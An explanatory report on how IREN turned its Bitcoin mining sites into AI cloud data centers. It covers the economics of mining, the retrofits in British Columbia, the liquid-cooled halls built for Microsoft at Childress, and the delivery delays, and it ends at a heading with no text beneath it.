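# IREN's conversion from Bitcoin mining to AI cloud, and its 5 GW power pipeline

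## What IREN was, and why a Bitcoin miner holds power that AI companies want

IREN Limited builds data centers and rents out the computers inside them. Two brothers from Sydney founded it in 2018 as Iris Energy, and for its first five years its business was mining Bitcoin. Most of its revenue now comes from AI cloud, which means renting out GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run most AI models, along with the power, cooling, network and software they need. IREN and other companies that mainly do this, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds. IREN stands out to investors for its access to electricity. In its results for the year to June 2026, IREN (2026) reported a pipeline of data center sites totaling more than 5 gigawatts in North America, Spain and Australia. It aimed to deliver about 0.3 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of 2026.

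Brothers Daniel and Will Roberts incorporated the company in New South Wales on 6 November 2018, according to IREN's *Investor FAQs*. Daniel came from infrastructure finance and had sat on the boards of businesses including airports, ports, gas pipelines, and wind and solar farms, according to The Wall Street Transcript's *Interview with the Co-Founder and Co-CEO* (2022). In January 2020 the company bought its first site, a 30-megawatt mine at Canal Flats in British Columbia. It tried to list on the Australian stock exchange but failed, probably because regulators were unsure how to treat a Bitcoin miner, according to The Nightly's *Iren*. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York instead, and trading began on 17 November 2021. Iris Energy's *Prospectus* (2021) put the share price at $28 and the sale at $231.5 million. Clifford Chance (2021), a law firm that advised on the listing, valued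 the whole company at $1.5 billion. The founders' special class of shares carried about 78% of the votes after the sale, which largely gave them control over any later change of direction.

### How mining turns electricity into revenue

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers around the world keep a shared ledger of payments, and roughly every ten minutes one miner wins the right to add the next batch, called a block. To win, a miner's machine combines the block's contents with a trial number, runs the result through a formula called SHA-256, and checks whether the output falls below a threshold. Each try is called a hash, and trial and error is the only known way to find a winning number. The winner collects newly issued Bitcoin and the fees on the block's payments. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' hashing and pay each member daily in proportion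 to its contribution, so a mining company's income depends on its share of the world's hashing.

Bitcoin is mined with ASICs, chips built for a single job. A mining ASIC has the SHA-256 hash function built into its circuits, which makes it far more efficient at hashing than any general processor but useless for everything else. No software update can turn it into a GPU, which is programmable and has thousands of small arithmetic units suited to the multiplications in a neural network.

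The figures Iris Energy gave its first public investors can be used to compare the energy cost of mining a Bitcoin with the revenue from it. In September 2021 the whole Bitcoin network ran at about 140 exahashes per second (one exahash is a quintillion hashes) and issued 328,500 Bitcoin a year, so a miner running at one exahash per second could expect about 2,350 Bitcoin a year. With the machines Iris Energy had on order, hashing at that rate took about 30 megawatts, or 112 megawatt-hours per Bitcoin. At the company's power price of 3.98 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy cost about $4,500, before a standing monthly charge and other expenses. Iris Energy estimated the whole market at $16 billion a year, which is about $49,000 of revenue per Bitcoin.

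A gap that wide attracts competitors. The network makes the guessing harder as hashing power grows, so that it issues the same number of coins however many machines are running. Each new machine therefore cuts the income of the existing ones. The reward for each block also halves about every four years, most recently in 2024. A miner cannot influence the price of Bitcoin and buys much the same machines as its rivals, but it can choose where to plug them in.

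Iris Energy looked for sites in two kinds of power market. British Columbia has regulated prices and had more hydroelectric power than its shrinking industries could use. At Mackenzie, one of the company's sites there, the pulp and paper industry was closing down. Texas has a wholesale market in which prices swing with the weather. The sites could be remote, because a mine exchanges only short messages with its mining pool and has no customers nearby, but they needed large grid connections, because revenue rose with every megawatt.

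Miners in Texas had a further advantage because they could switch off when power was expensive. A mine that shuts down for an hour loses only that hour's Bitcoin. On the 2021 figures above, mining brought in about $435 per megawatt-hour, so a miner made more money by switching off whenever power cost more than that. Grid operators also pay large users to cut their consumption when supply is short. In August 2023, responding to the power market in this way brought the net electricity cost at the company's Childress site to about minus 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Iris Energy's *Negative 8c Power at Childress in August*. For each Bitcoin it mined, the site earned about as much from its dealings in power as from the coin itself. That was one volatile month at one site, but it explains why miners sought out a market that might have alarmed other heavy users of electricity.

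### A default, a new name and the first GPUs

The price of Bitcoin peaked in the month of the listing and was about 70% lower a year later (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). Iris Energy had borrowed to buy many of its machines, and had placed both the machines and the debt in separate subsidiaries. Two of these owed more than $107 million. Together they made about $2 million a month in gross profit from mining but had to pay $7 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Crypto firm Iris Energy defaults on some of its debts*. The parent company declined to make up the difference, and the subsidiaries missed a payment on 8 November 2022.

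Iris Energy then unplugged the machines that secured the loans, which were most of its machines. This freed about 90 megawatts, and the company told the US securities regulator that its data center capacity and its plans for new sites were unaffected, according to The Block's *Bitcoin miner Iris Energy unplugs hardware collateralizing over $100 million in loans*. The lender had a claim on hardware that was losing value every month, while the company kept the land, the substations and the right to draw power. In November 2025, IREN (2025) still listed proceedings over the default among its risks.

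In 2021 the company listed "high-performance computing services" and hydrogen production as potential uses of its sites. On 29 August 2023, Iris Energy (2023) announced the purchase of its first GPUs for AI, 248 of Nvidia's then-newest model, the H100, for about $10 million. It said Bitcoin mining was still its core business and that it would use the GPUs to test its buildings and show prospective customers what the buildings could do. On 14 February 2024, Iris Energy (2024) added 568 more for $22 million, for a total of 816. The next day the company took the name IREN, already its ticker symbol, and said its business and goals were unchanged. It changed its legal name on 28 November 2024, after a shareholder vote.

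### What an AI data center gains from a mining site, and what it must add

An AI company can get chips sooner than it can get the power to run them. In February 2024, IREN expected its 568 new GPUs to be delivered and working by the end of June. In November 2025, it expected the substation for the second part of Sweetwater, a Texas site where it already counted the power as secured, to be switched on in late 2027. A company without a site would also have to find land, apply for power and wait for engineers to study the request. A mining company that did all this years ago to mine Bitcoin can offer a customer a shorter wait.

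The same electricity also brings in more revenue from AI computing than from mining, which gives a miner with spare power a reason to switch. The 2021 example comes to about $3.8 million of mining revenue a year for each megawatt of machines, when Bitcoin was close to its record price. IREN's November 2025 contract with Microsoft should bring in an average of $1.94 billion a year from 200 megawatts of computing, or $9.7 million per megawatt. GPUs cost much more than mining machines, so the difference in profit is smaller than the difference in revenue.

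Iris Energy could convert from Bitcoin mining to AI because it controlled its sites. It owned its data centers and electrical equipment, and held its land freehold or on long leases, so it would keep the sites after removing the mining machines. Some other miners rented space in other companies' data centers.

A mining hall is close to a large shed with fans that blow air over the machines to carry off the heat. In August 2023, IREN expected that its halls would need "no material modifications" for GPUs. But by November 2025, it said the halls it was building for Microsoft at Childress would have racks that draw 130 to 200 kilowatts each. Air cannot carry away that much heat from such a small space, so liquid has to run through plates fixed to the chips.

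Reliability has to improve too. A mine needs no batteries or generators because it loses only the coins it would have mined during an outage, whereas an interrupted training run can lose work and leave thousands of expensive GPUs idle. IREN's contracts contain service commitments, and it warns investors that missing them could lead to damages or the loss of a customer. Its design for Childress therefore lets staff take any part of the power or cooling system out of service for repair while the computers keep running, a feature called "concurrent maintainability".

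The other big addition is the network, because a mine needs only an ordinary internet connection. GPUs training one model together exchange results continuously over fast links inside the hall, and customers need high-capacity fiber to move data in and out.

The miner could profit from turning the power off, but an AI customer wants it on at every hour of the year. A grid connection that served a mine well is therefore worth less to the AI customer if the grid operator may interrupt it.

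### Gross megawatts, IT megawatts and the steps to a paying GPU

A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. Both measure how fast a site can draw electricity. The energy it uses is its actual draw multiplied by time, so a site drawing 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour.

Data center companies quote megawatts in two ways. Gross megawatts are all the power a site can draw from the grid. IT megawatts, written MW (IT), are the part that reaches the computing equipment. A site with a 100 MW connection might use 25 MW for cooling, electrical losses and other overheads when its halls are full. That leaves 75 MW for the computers, enough for 500 racks of 150 kilowatts each. One company could correctly announce that site as 100 MW and another as 75 MW. IREN uses both measures, sometimes in adjacent lines. In November 2025 it listed Childress at 750 MW, the gross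 figure for the whole campus, and the four halls for Microsoft at 200 MW, their IT load.

Between a request for power and a GPU that earns money lie roughly these steps:

1. The developer secures a piece of land and asks the owner of the local network for a certain number of megawatts.
2. Engineers at the network company or the grid operator study whether the existing lines can carry the load, and what they would have to build if not.
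3. The two sides sign a grid connection agreement, which sets how much power the site may draw, when, and at whose cost. IREN calls capacity that it says it holds by agreement "secured power".
4. Contractors build the substation and any new lines, and the network company energizes the substation, that is, switches it on. The land beside it may still be empty.
5. The developer builds the data center, with its cooling, backup power and network, or converts an old hall.
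6. The GPUs arrive and technicians install them. Customers sometimes pay part of the price before service starts, and IREN uses these prepayments to help buy the chips.
7. Technicians commission the system and test it under load.
8. The customer accepts it, and the revenue begins.

The steps don't always happen in this order. Microsoft signed its contract in November 2025, before IREN delivered the first of the four halls the following August. Reaching one step also doesn't guarantee the next. IREN warns that the power at its secured sites could prove "materially less than initially expected", or come too late. IREN also expects revenue to build up over the months after it delivers a data center, as testing and acceptance proceed.

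The company's favorite measure of progress, annualized run-rate revenue (ARR), can include GPUs that are not yet operating. IREN multiplies the hourly price of the GPUs under contract by the 8,760 hours in a year, then adds extras such as storage. A GPU rented at $3 an hour would count as $26,280. In late August 2026 IREN reported $4 billion of contracted ARR for its 2026 capacity, of which $1 billion was operating and $3 billion was for GPUs that had not yet started running.

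Accounting revenue is the safer guide to what has changed. IREN's financial year ends on 30 June, and the first two rows below come from its annual results. The last row covers only three months and comes from Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. Leasing brought in $65 million of that quarter's $200 million in AI cloud revenue, and cloud services brought in the rest, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). Mining revenue shrank as IREN retired machines to make room for GPUs. Total revenue was $228 million, still slightly below the $240 million of the same quarter a year earlier, when nearly all of it came from Bitcoin.

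| Period | Bitcoin mining | AI cloud | AI cloud's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 (year to June 2025) | $484.6m | $16.4m | 3% |
| Fiscal 2026 (year to June 2026) | $578.2m | $128.8m | 18% |
| Quarter to September 2026 | $28m | $200m | 88% |

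## British Columbia: replacing mining machines with GPUs in existing buildings

IREN began its conversion at its three Bitcoin mines in British Columbia, which together can draw about 160 MW from the provincial grid. They make up only about 3% of the 5 GW pipeline. Because they have had power for years, though, they show what a conversion takes when the grid connection is not the obstacle.

Canal Flats is on the site of a closed lumber mill, and Mackenzie occupies 11 acres that the company acquired from the local district, according to Baxtel's directory page *IREN: Mackenzie BC*. All three sites run almost entirely on hydroelectricity. Their customers include Together AI and Fireworks AI, which help businesses adapt and run open AI models, and Fluidstack, another neocloud, according to *Neocloud Iren goes big on U.S. data centres as Canadian expansion slows* (Hemmadi, 2026).

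| Site | Grid capacity | Start | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince George | 50 MW | Opened 2022 | GPUs running, probably at full contracted capacity since August 2026 |
| Mackenzie | 80 MW | Opened 2022 | GPU installation due in the second half of 2026 |
| Canal Flats | 30 MW | Bought January 2020 | Removal of miners under way in early 2026 |

IREN converted Prince George first. On an investor call in early 2026, transcribed by Equibles, managers said they had finished fitting out its halls for air-cooled Nvidia B200 and B300 GPUs and were waiting for the rest of the GPUs to arrive. They were preparing the other two sites in the same way. By 19 May, every GPU at Prince George was running or being set up, but the Mackenzie buildings were not yet ready for theirs, according to CKPGToday's *IREN expands data centres in Prince George and Mackenzie* (2026). IREN did not announce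 a loan for the Mackenzie GPUs until August.

In November 2025, IREN aimed to finish all three conversions by the end of 2026. It now aims to deliver 0.3 GW of IT capacity across the company by then, including 0.2 GW from the four Microsoft halls in Texas. Prince George and Mackenzie could together supply roughly the other 0.1 GW after cooling and losses, so IREN could meet the target without Canal Flats.

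### What changes inside a hall

The conversion keeps the land, the building shell and the substation, but most of the equipment between the transformer and the chip is new. IREN has published little about its own retrofits, so the steps below follow general practice unless a source is cited.

Crews first unplug and remove the mining machines, and the hall stops earning revenue. A Bitmain S21 Pro, one of the models IREN was retiring in 2026, is a small box that draws about 3.5 kilowatts and sits on a shelf with many others. The owner sells the old machines, moves them to another mine or scraps them.

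Electricians then rebuild the power distribution. The substation and the main lines across the site can stay because the total load is about the same. A miner runs on a single feed and stops if that feed fails. A GPU server has several power supplies, which electricians normally connect to two separate feeds so that a fault or repair on one does not stop the server. This requires new switchboards, cables and rack connections. IREN's $140.4 million write-down in the March quarter of 2026 covered displaced electrical equipment as well as miners, according to The Energy Mag's *IREN Shares Jump 16% as Bitcoin Mining Retreat Fuels AI Expansion* (2026). The halls therefore needed more change than IREN had expected in 2023.

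Any backup power has to be added, because a Bitcoin mine has none. Batteries carry the load for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start. Some operators back up only the network, storage and controls, and let the GPUs stop in an outage, because a training run can restart from its last saved copy. Stopping is harder to accept for a customer that uses the GPUs to handle live requests from its own users, so how much backup a hall needs depends on the contract.

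A former Bitcoin mining building helps most with cooling. Twenty S21 Pros on one set of shelves give off about 70 kilowatts of heat, more than most server racks, so the building already has the fans and openings to move a lot of air. But mining machines tolerate dust and wide swings in temperature and humidity better than GPU servers do. A retrofit adds filters, partitions that keep hot exhaust away from the cold intake, and temperature controls that mix some exhaust into the incoming air in winter. British Columbia's cool climate reduces the need for mechanical chilling.

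The mine's network is of little use to a GPU cluster. In a common design, each GPU has its own high-speed link to a first layer of switches, and an equal number of links connect that layer to a second, so that any GPU can exchange data with any other at full speed. IREN planned about 63,000 GPUs for British Columbia, of which 40,000 were for Mackenzie and Canal Flats, according to AllMind's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. That leaves about 23,000 for Prince George, which would need about 46,000 links in this design, not counting the separate networks for storage and management.

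Technicians then run the servers at full load, usually for days, because faulty chips and cables tend to fail early. They also test large groups of GPUs exchanging data at once, since one bad link can slow a whole training run. The customer then runs its own checks against the contract, and billing starts when the customer accepts the system.

Customers also look at software and security, where IREN had a weak start. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested its service in March 2025 for the research firm SemiAnalysis and rated it "Underperforming" in their review, *IREN/Iris Energy*. They wrote that IREN was building a neocloud with no relevant experience on its team, but thought the rating could rise quickly if it fixed critical gaps, including security attestation (outside proof of its security practices) and a lack of modern GPUs. IREN has since filled the GPU gap with B200s and B300s at Prince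 George.

The last steps took months at Prince George. In its results for the March quarter, IREN (2026) reported contracts there with an ARR of $0.5 billion, or $125 million a quarter. Yet AI cloud revenue from all of IREN's sites was only $34 million in that quarter and $71 million in the next. In late August IREN put its operating ARR at $1 billion. If the first Microsoft hall, delivered that month, accounted for 25% of the Microsoft contract's $1.94 billion a year, the rest of the operating ARR would be a little over $500 million, about what Prince George has under contract. This would mean the site reached full operation around six months after its halls were ready. IREN had hoped to reach an ARR of more than $500 million by the end of March.

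### Why the densest racks need other buildings

The amount of air that must pass through each rack limits air cooling. Removing one kilowatt of heat takes about 0.055 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 15°C. A 40-kilowatt rack of air-cooled servers therefore needs about 2.2 cubic meters per second, which flows through a rack front of 1.2 square meters at just under 2 meters per second. A 130-kilowatt rack would need 7.2 cubic meters per second, flowing at 6 meters per second. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the airflow, so the 130-kilowatt rack would need more than 30 times as much fan power as the 40-kilowatt rack.

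Operators can avoid this by spreading the chips out. B200 and B300 GPUs come in servers of eight, and a hall with plenty of floor space can hold just a few servers per rack. Spreading the chips out does not work for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a single rack in which 72 GPUs work almost as one processor. Copper cables connect the GPUs, and at these speeds copper works only over a meter or two, so the chips have to sit close together. Liquid has to carry off most of the heat, which requires pipes to every rack, pumps, heat exchangers and outdoor coolers. The racks are also much heavier than a shelf of mining machines. An owner could fit all of this into an old mining hall, but a new building is often simpler.

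In its update for August 2025, IREN reported that construction of a new liquid-cooled data center for GB300 NVL72 systems was "well underway" at Prince George, alongside the retrofit of the existing halls. A year later, it announced new liquid-cooled deployments at Prince George, Mackenzie and Canal Flats for 2027, in addition to its company-wide target of 0.8 GW (IT) for that year. It did not give the size of any of these deployments.

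IREN says these additions are meant to use "power headroom", the gap between the power a site is allowed to draw and the power it actually draws. This gap can exist because servers rarely all run at their rated maximum at once, or because cooling uses less power than the designers allowed for. Using it lets IREN add GPUs without requesting a larger grid connection, but the three sites total only 160 MW, so the additions will probably be small compared with the Texas halls.

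### Revenue and equipment cost per megawatt

A comparison of revenue per megawatt shows why IREN gives up a working mine. In the quarter to September 2025, before the large-scale removal of machines, IREN earned $232.9 million from mining. Multiplying the fleet's hashrate by the energy each hash takes gives its load. Assume that the fleet averaged 45 exahashes per second, somewhat below the roughly 50 it had installed, and that it used 15 joules per terahash (a trillion hashes), which is the rating of the S21 Pro:

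- 45 exahashes per second is 45 million terahashes per second.
- At 15 joules each, that is 675 million joules per second, or 675 MW.
- $232.9 million times four quarters, divided by 675 MW, is about $1.4 million per megawatt-year.

The result does not depend much on the assumptions. At 50 exahashes per second, it falls to $1.2 million. Dividing by 910 MW, all the grid capacity IREN then listed for British Columbia and Childress, still gives $1.0 million.

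Prince George has $0.5 billion of contracted ARR on a 50 MW connection, or $10 million per megawatt-year, about seven times the mining figure. Across 23,000 GPUs, that is about $2.50 per GPU-hour. The comparison with mining is slightly inexact because the mining figure is revenue that IREN received, while ARR is calculated as if customers pay for every hour of the year.

Electricity also takes up a far smaller share of revenue in the AI business. Mining costs, which are largely electricity, were about a third of mining revenue in that September quarter. In August 2025, IREN's GPUs brought in $2.4 million and used about $40,000 of electricity, less than 2% of their revenue. Once a site holds GPUs, it therefore gains little from very cheap power, and its main advantage is having the power available.

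AI equipment costs far more per megawatt than mining equipment. IREN's $2.4 billion loan for Mackenzie, at 9.0% interest, covers 90% of the cost of the GPUs there, so the full cost is about $2.7 billion. If those GPUs fill the site's 80 MW, that is $33 million per megawatt. A new S21 Pro mining machine cost around $4,500 in 2024, and about 285 of them use a megawatt, so a megawatt of miners cost roughly $1.3 million.

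Mining could look better than GPUs per dollar spent on equipment. At the September 2025 figures, a megawatt of miners brought in about $0.9 million a year after running costs and would repay its purchase price in a year and a half. GPUs bought at the Mackenzie price and earning Prince George's revenue per megawatt would take more than three years, before running costs or interest. The comparison is rough, because IREN bought the Prince George GPUs earlier and has since signed contracts at higher prices. Still, it suggests that IREN is using borrowed money to earn more from a fixed amount of power. A GPU contract also sets the price for years ahead, while mining revenue moves with the price of Bitcoin and the number of competing machines.

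### What IREN gave up during the switch

A hall earns no revenue while it is being converted from mining to AI. The effect is visible in IREN's fiscal 2026 revenue, which covers the whole company, including the mining halls at Childress. The December-quarter figures for mining and AI cloud are the annual totals minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter to | Bitcoin mining | AI cloud | Total revenue | Impairments |
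|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $232.9m | $7.3m | $240.3m | $16.3m |
| December 2025 | $167.4m | $17.4m | $184.7m | $31.8m |
| March 2026 | $111.2m | $33.6m | $144.8m | $140.4m |
| June 2026 | $66.7m | $70.5m | $137.2m | $450.4m |

If total revenue had stayed at its September 2025 level, IREN would have taken in about $254 million more over the next three quarters. This overstates the cost of the conversion, because the price of Bitcoin was falling and the machines would have earned less anyway. IREN blamed the drop in the March quarter on both the lower Bitcoin price and the removal of machines "ahead of GPU installation and billing". It also saved on electricity. Revenue fell by $39.9 million that quarter, but direct costs fell by $25.9 million. Telecompaper reported that total revenue was back up to $228 million in the quarter to September 2026.

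The larger cost was the lost value of the mining machines. A company records an impairment, or write-down, when it no longer expects to recover an asset's book value. No cash leaves the company then, because it has already paid for the asset, but most of that money is lost. IREN's impairments for fiscal 2026 came to $638.8 million, mainly on retired mining hardware, and exceeded its mining revenue for the year.

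The Canadian sites can account for only part of the year's charge. IREN attributed the December quarter's $31.8 million to the conversion in British Columbia. But filling all 160 MW there with new S21 Pros would have cost only about $210 million, so most of the year's charge must relate to machines at Childress, where IREN is also clearing mining halls for GPUs.

IREN recovers little money by selling its old machines. At the end of March 2026 it had about 5,800 S21 Pros up for sale, which together use 20 MW. It valued everything it held for sale at $6.5 million on its balance sheet, so it expected at most about $1,100 for each machine, perhaps a quarter of the price of a new one. The only buyers are other miners, who pay less when the price of Bitcoin falls.

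### Limits on power in British Columbia

The province now restricts how much power either business can get for a new site. In December 2022, its government suspended new grid connections for cryptocurrency mining, after all three of IREN's mines had opened. Hemmadi reported that BC Hydro, the provincial power company, is also rationing electricity for data centers, offering 400 MW to the whole sector over two years. IREN's smallest planned site in the United States is one and a half times that size, and BC Hydro is unlikely to give the whole amount to one bidder.

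These limits make an existing connection more valuable, since IREN can put GPUs on power it already has while a newcomer must compete for a share. They also leave IREN little room to grow in the province. Kent Draper, its chief commercial officer, told Hemmadi that the company had come to British Columbia for what was then a large amount of power, but that it "doesn't look so large anymore." IREN is still considering other sites in Canada, possibly in Alberta, but Draper called the regulatory environment there "more challenging" than in the United States. The company's new U.S. sites total 4.35 GW.

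## Childress, Texas: new halls for Microsoft, and why they are late

The grid connection at Childress, in the Texas Panhandle, is 750 MW, almost five times the total for IREN's three Canadian sites. IREN put up four new buildings there for Microsoft, its largest customer, instead of refitting old ones. Each of the buildings, called Horizon 1 to 4, is meant to hold 50 MW (IT) of liquid-cooled GPUs. IREN planned to deliver all four during 2026 and delivered the first in August. In November it said the rest would probably come in January or February 2027, although the campus already had power for them.

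### From mine to AI campus

Childress is on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. On its August 2025 results call, IREN said its operating capacity had more than tripled, to 810 MW. British Columbia accounted for 160 MW of that, as it had since 2022, so the Childress mine must have grown from less than 110 MW to 650 MW in about a year. A mining hall can be built that quickly because it is simple and no customer has to approve it. Each machine starts earning when it is plugged in, even if the rest of the hall isn't ready.

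The campus can't draw more than 750 MW, so the GPUs have to displace miners. IREN's company-wide target for 2027 is 0.8 GW (IT), which corresponds to 1.2 GW of gross capacity in The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026), or about 1.5 gross megawatts for each IT megawatt. At that ratio, the four halls would need roughly 300 MW, leaving 450 MW for everything else, 200 MW less than the mine had in mid-2025. IREN has set aside 60 MW of the existing halls for a contract with Nvidia, and in November 2025 it was already working on designs to convert the entire campus to liquid-cooled AI. Anthony Lewis, its chief financial officer, said on the November 2026 results call that IREN aimed to have mostly finished retiring its miners by the end of December, according to 金融界's account, *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026).

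IREN also buys power differently for the new halls, because Microsoft's GPUs have to run even when power is expensive. IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes agreements with JPMorgan Chase and a Goldman Sachs affiliate that hedge energy costs for the subsidiary serving Microsoft.

### What Microsoft agreed to buy

IREN had started building Horizon 1 by August 2025, before it had a contract with Microsoft. They signed on 2 November, and IREN announced the deal the next day. Microsoft agreed to pay about $9.7 billion over an average term of five years for dedicated use of Nvidia GB300 GPUs. On its call that month, IREN said it would deploy 76,000 GPUs in four phases of 19,000, one for each hall. At the expected average of $1.94 billion a year, Microsoft is paying about $2.91 per GPU-hour.

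Microsoft also agreed to pay 20% of each hall's contract value before that hall's delivery date. It gets the money back as credits against its fees, starting after the 24th month of service. *Adding It Up* (2026), by the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, calculates from IREN's filings that these prepayments total $1,932.8 million, about one year of fees. In effect, the prepayments are an interest-free loan to IREN for at least two years.

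Most of that money goes toward GPUs and related equipment, which IREN agreed to buy from Dell for $5.8 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion Deal With Data Center Firm IREN* (2025). The prepayment covers a third of the bill, and a $3.6 billion loan covers most of the rest. The equipment comes to about $76,000 per GPU. TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity* reports that Dell was to supply it in batches from March 2026, and that IREN's parent company unconditionally guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations under the purchase. IREN therefore owes Dell for the equipment even if the halls are late.

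The contract also changed the buildings. Within days of signing, IREN listed "significant enhancements" to its original Horizon design, including concurrent maintainability and joining the halls into "100MW superclusters" for training. GPUs in two halls have to work on the same model, so they need fast links between buildings as well as inside them.

### Why 2.6 kilowatts per GPU calls for liquid

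Dividing 200 MW by 76,000 GPUs gives 2.63 kilowatts for each. The GPU itself can draw about 1.4 kilowatts. The rest goes to the ordinary processors that feed it, the switches and storage it shares with other GPUs, and some spare capacity. These GPUs come in GB300 NVL72 racks, so the load per rack follows:

- 19,000 GPUs in a hall, at 72 to a rack, fill about 264 racks.
- 50 MW divided among 264 racks is about 189 kilowatts per rack.
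- A GB300 rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts of that. The remaining 50 kilowatts or so is available for network and storage equipment elsewhere in the hall, and as a margin.

Both figures fall within the 130 to 200 kilowatts per rack that IREN planned for. The upper end probably leaves room for denser racks when these GPUs wear out.

A 140-kilowatt rack is too dense to cool with air alone. A liter of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air, so a flow of 2.2 liters per second, warming by 15°C, could carry off the rack's heat. A pipe a few centimeters wide can carry that much water.

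Direct-to-chip cooling, the usual arrangement, runs coolant through fine channels in a plate on each chip. Pumps send the warm coolant to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to a second loop, filled with water. That loop runs to large outdoor coolers, and the same water recirculates. Fairly warm coolant works because the chips run hot, so a site in Texas can do without mechanical chilling for much of the year. Fans still cool the parts that have no plate.

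The pipes lengthen the schedule because crews have to flush out grit that would block the fine channels before connecting any servers, and then test the pipes for leaks. The pumps also need backup power, since a rack this dense overheats very quickly once the flow stops.

### The delivery record

IREN described the schedule for the four halls in much the same way for most of a year:

- In November 2025, it promised "phased deployments" at Childress through 2026.
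- On 5 February 2026, IREN (2026) reported that construction of all four was "progressing to schedule".
- In May, IREN had all four on track for delivery by the end of the year.
- On 17 August, The Block reported the delivery of Horizon 1. Nvidia had also given it "Exemplar Cloud" status, which it grants to cloud services that meet its standards for performance and reliability.
- On 27 August, IREN reported that Horizon 2 was in commissioning and that Horizons 3 and 4 were in late-stage construction. It was aiming to deliver all three in the last quarter of the year.
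- On 5 November, co-chief executive Daniel Roberts told investors that delivery would move to January and could well slip to the end of February, depending on suppliers.

IREN delayed its main revenue target along with the halls. In November 2025, it aimed for an ARR of $3.4 billion by the end of 2026. It raised the figure to $3.7 billion in May 2026 and to $4 billion in August, then in November moved the date to January 2027, or possibly the end of February.

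The three late halls account for only about half of the missing revenue. At the contract's average rate, each hall is worth $485 million a year, so the three would add just under $1.5 billion to the autumn ARR of $1 billion. The other $1.5 billion has to come from other customers' GPUs. If all of those GPUs start on time, IREN would end 2026 with an ARR of about $2.5 billion.

Roberts also described the state of each hall on the November call. The table combines his account, as 金融界 reported it, with what IREN said in August.

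| Hall | Building | GPUs | Still to do in early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1 | Delivered in August | Delivered and accepted | Its share of the network changes |
| Horizon 2 | Finished, racks powered, fiber laid | Installed | Dell's commissioning, network changes, acceptance |
| Horizon 3 | Power on in all three data rooms | All on site | Network changes, testing, acceptance |
| Horizon 4 | In late-stage construction in August | Due within weeks | Installation and everything after it |

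IREN says that after the August delivery, Microsoft asked for changes to part of the network so that the whole 200 MW could serve the newest frontier models. Roberts said the work involved new cables, labor and a different installation method, and called the extra cost completely insignificant.

The amount of cabling helps explain why a cheap change can take weeks. If the halls use the common two-layer network design, with two links for every GPU, each hall has about 38,000 links and the four halls have about 152,000. Technicians have to label and test whatever they replace, then run the GPUs together again to find bad connections.

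Microsoft has probably been paying for Horizon 1 in the meantime. IREN booked $65 million of leasing revenue in the quarter to September. One hall earns about that much in seven weeks at the contract's average rate, which is consistent with payments starting in mid-August. IREN also expected to book about a quarter of its $1 billion operating ARR as revenue in the quarter to December, which would be hard to do if Horizon 1 had stopped earning during the rework.

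### Who blamed whom

Microsoft has said little in public. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, reported capital spending of $45.2 billion for July to September, the company's first quarter, and explained the figure by saying that "some third-party capacity deliveries we expected in Q1 were delayed", as quoted in Moadel's *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay* (2026). Hood had now raised similar problems on three results calls, according to *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出* in the Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞. Spending was about $5 billion below Microsoft's plan. Hood did not name a supplier.

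The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 November that IREN was one of the late suppliers, and that delays at Childress had led Microsoft to postpone spending planned for the September quarter. It wasn't clear how much of the $5 billion was due to IREN.

Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital spending and counts most of a lease's value when the lease begins. If it treats the Horizon halls that way, each hall would add as much as $2.4 billion to its capital spending in the quarter when Microsoft takes it over, so two late halls could explain most of the gap. But neither Microsoft nor IREN has said that Microsoft expected two more halls by September, and Microsoft also rents from several other neoclouds.

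Bloomberg followed with a wider story on 5 November. According to a summary by 信報財經新聞, some senior Microsoft executives felt "buyer's remorse" over their neocloud deals because of late projects, regulatory obstacles and high costs. Microsoft was tightening its involvement in projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale, another neocloud. It was leaving projects it thought risky and debating whether to sign new neocloud contracts.

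CNBC reported the next day, also citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft had not decided which providers to stop using. CNBC's list of Microsoft's neoclouds included IREN and five others, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). A Microsoft spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied a review, but told CNBC that the company uses its own data centers, leased ones and outside partners. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said Microsoft adjusts large infrastructure plans as circumstances change.

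The same article mentioned concern about wiring at the unfinished Texas site but did not say who had raised it. The concern could be about faulty work or about the recabling that IREN says Microsoft asked for.

In its written results on 5 November, IREN blamed the delay on an unnamed customer's design revision and supplier timing, and said the $4 billion of ARR was still under contract and funded. On the call that evening, Roberts said the customer was Microsoft. CNBC also reported that Microsoft had requested a networking upgrade, which gives his account some support from outside IREN.

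The request doesn't fully explain the shortfall that Hood described, though. Roberts said the request came after the delivery of Horizon 1 in August, when IREN's public schedule already put the other three halls in the last quarter of the year. A change to those halls can explain a delay to January, but it can't easily explain why Microsoft was missing capacity it had expected by the end of September.

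If The Information's sources are right, Microsoft had been counting on an earlier schedule than the one IREN gave investors, and some of the halls were late before anyone asked for new cables. Dell's deliveries, which were due to begin in March 2026, would fit an earlier schedule. But most of the missing capacity could have belonged to other suppliers. IREN had a reason to stress the customer's request, since investors forgive such changes more easily than slow construction. It has not said how much of the delay comes from suppliers.

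### What lateness can cost

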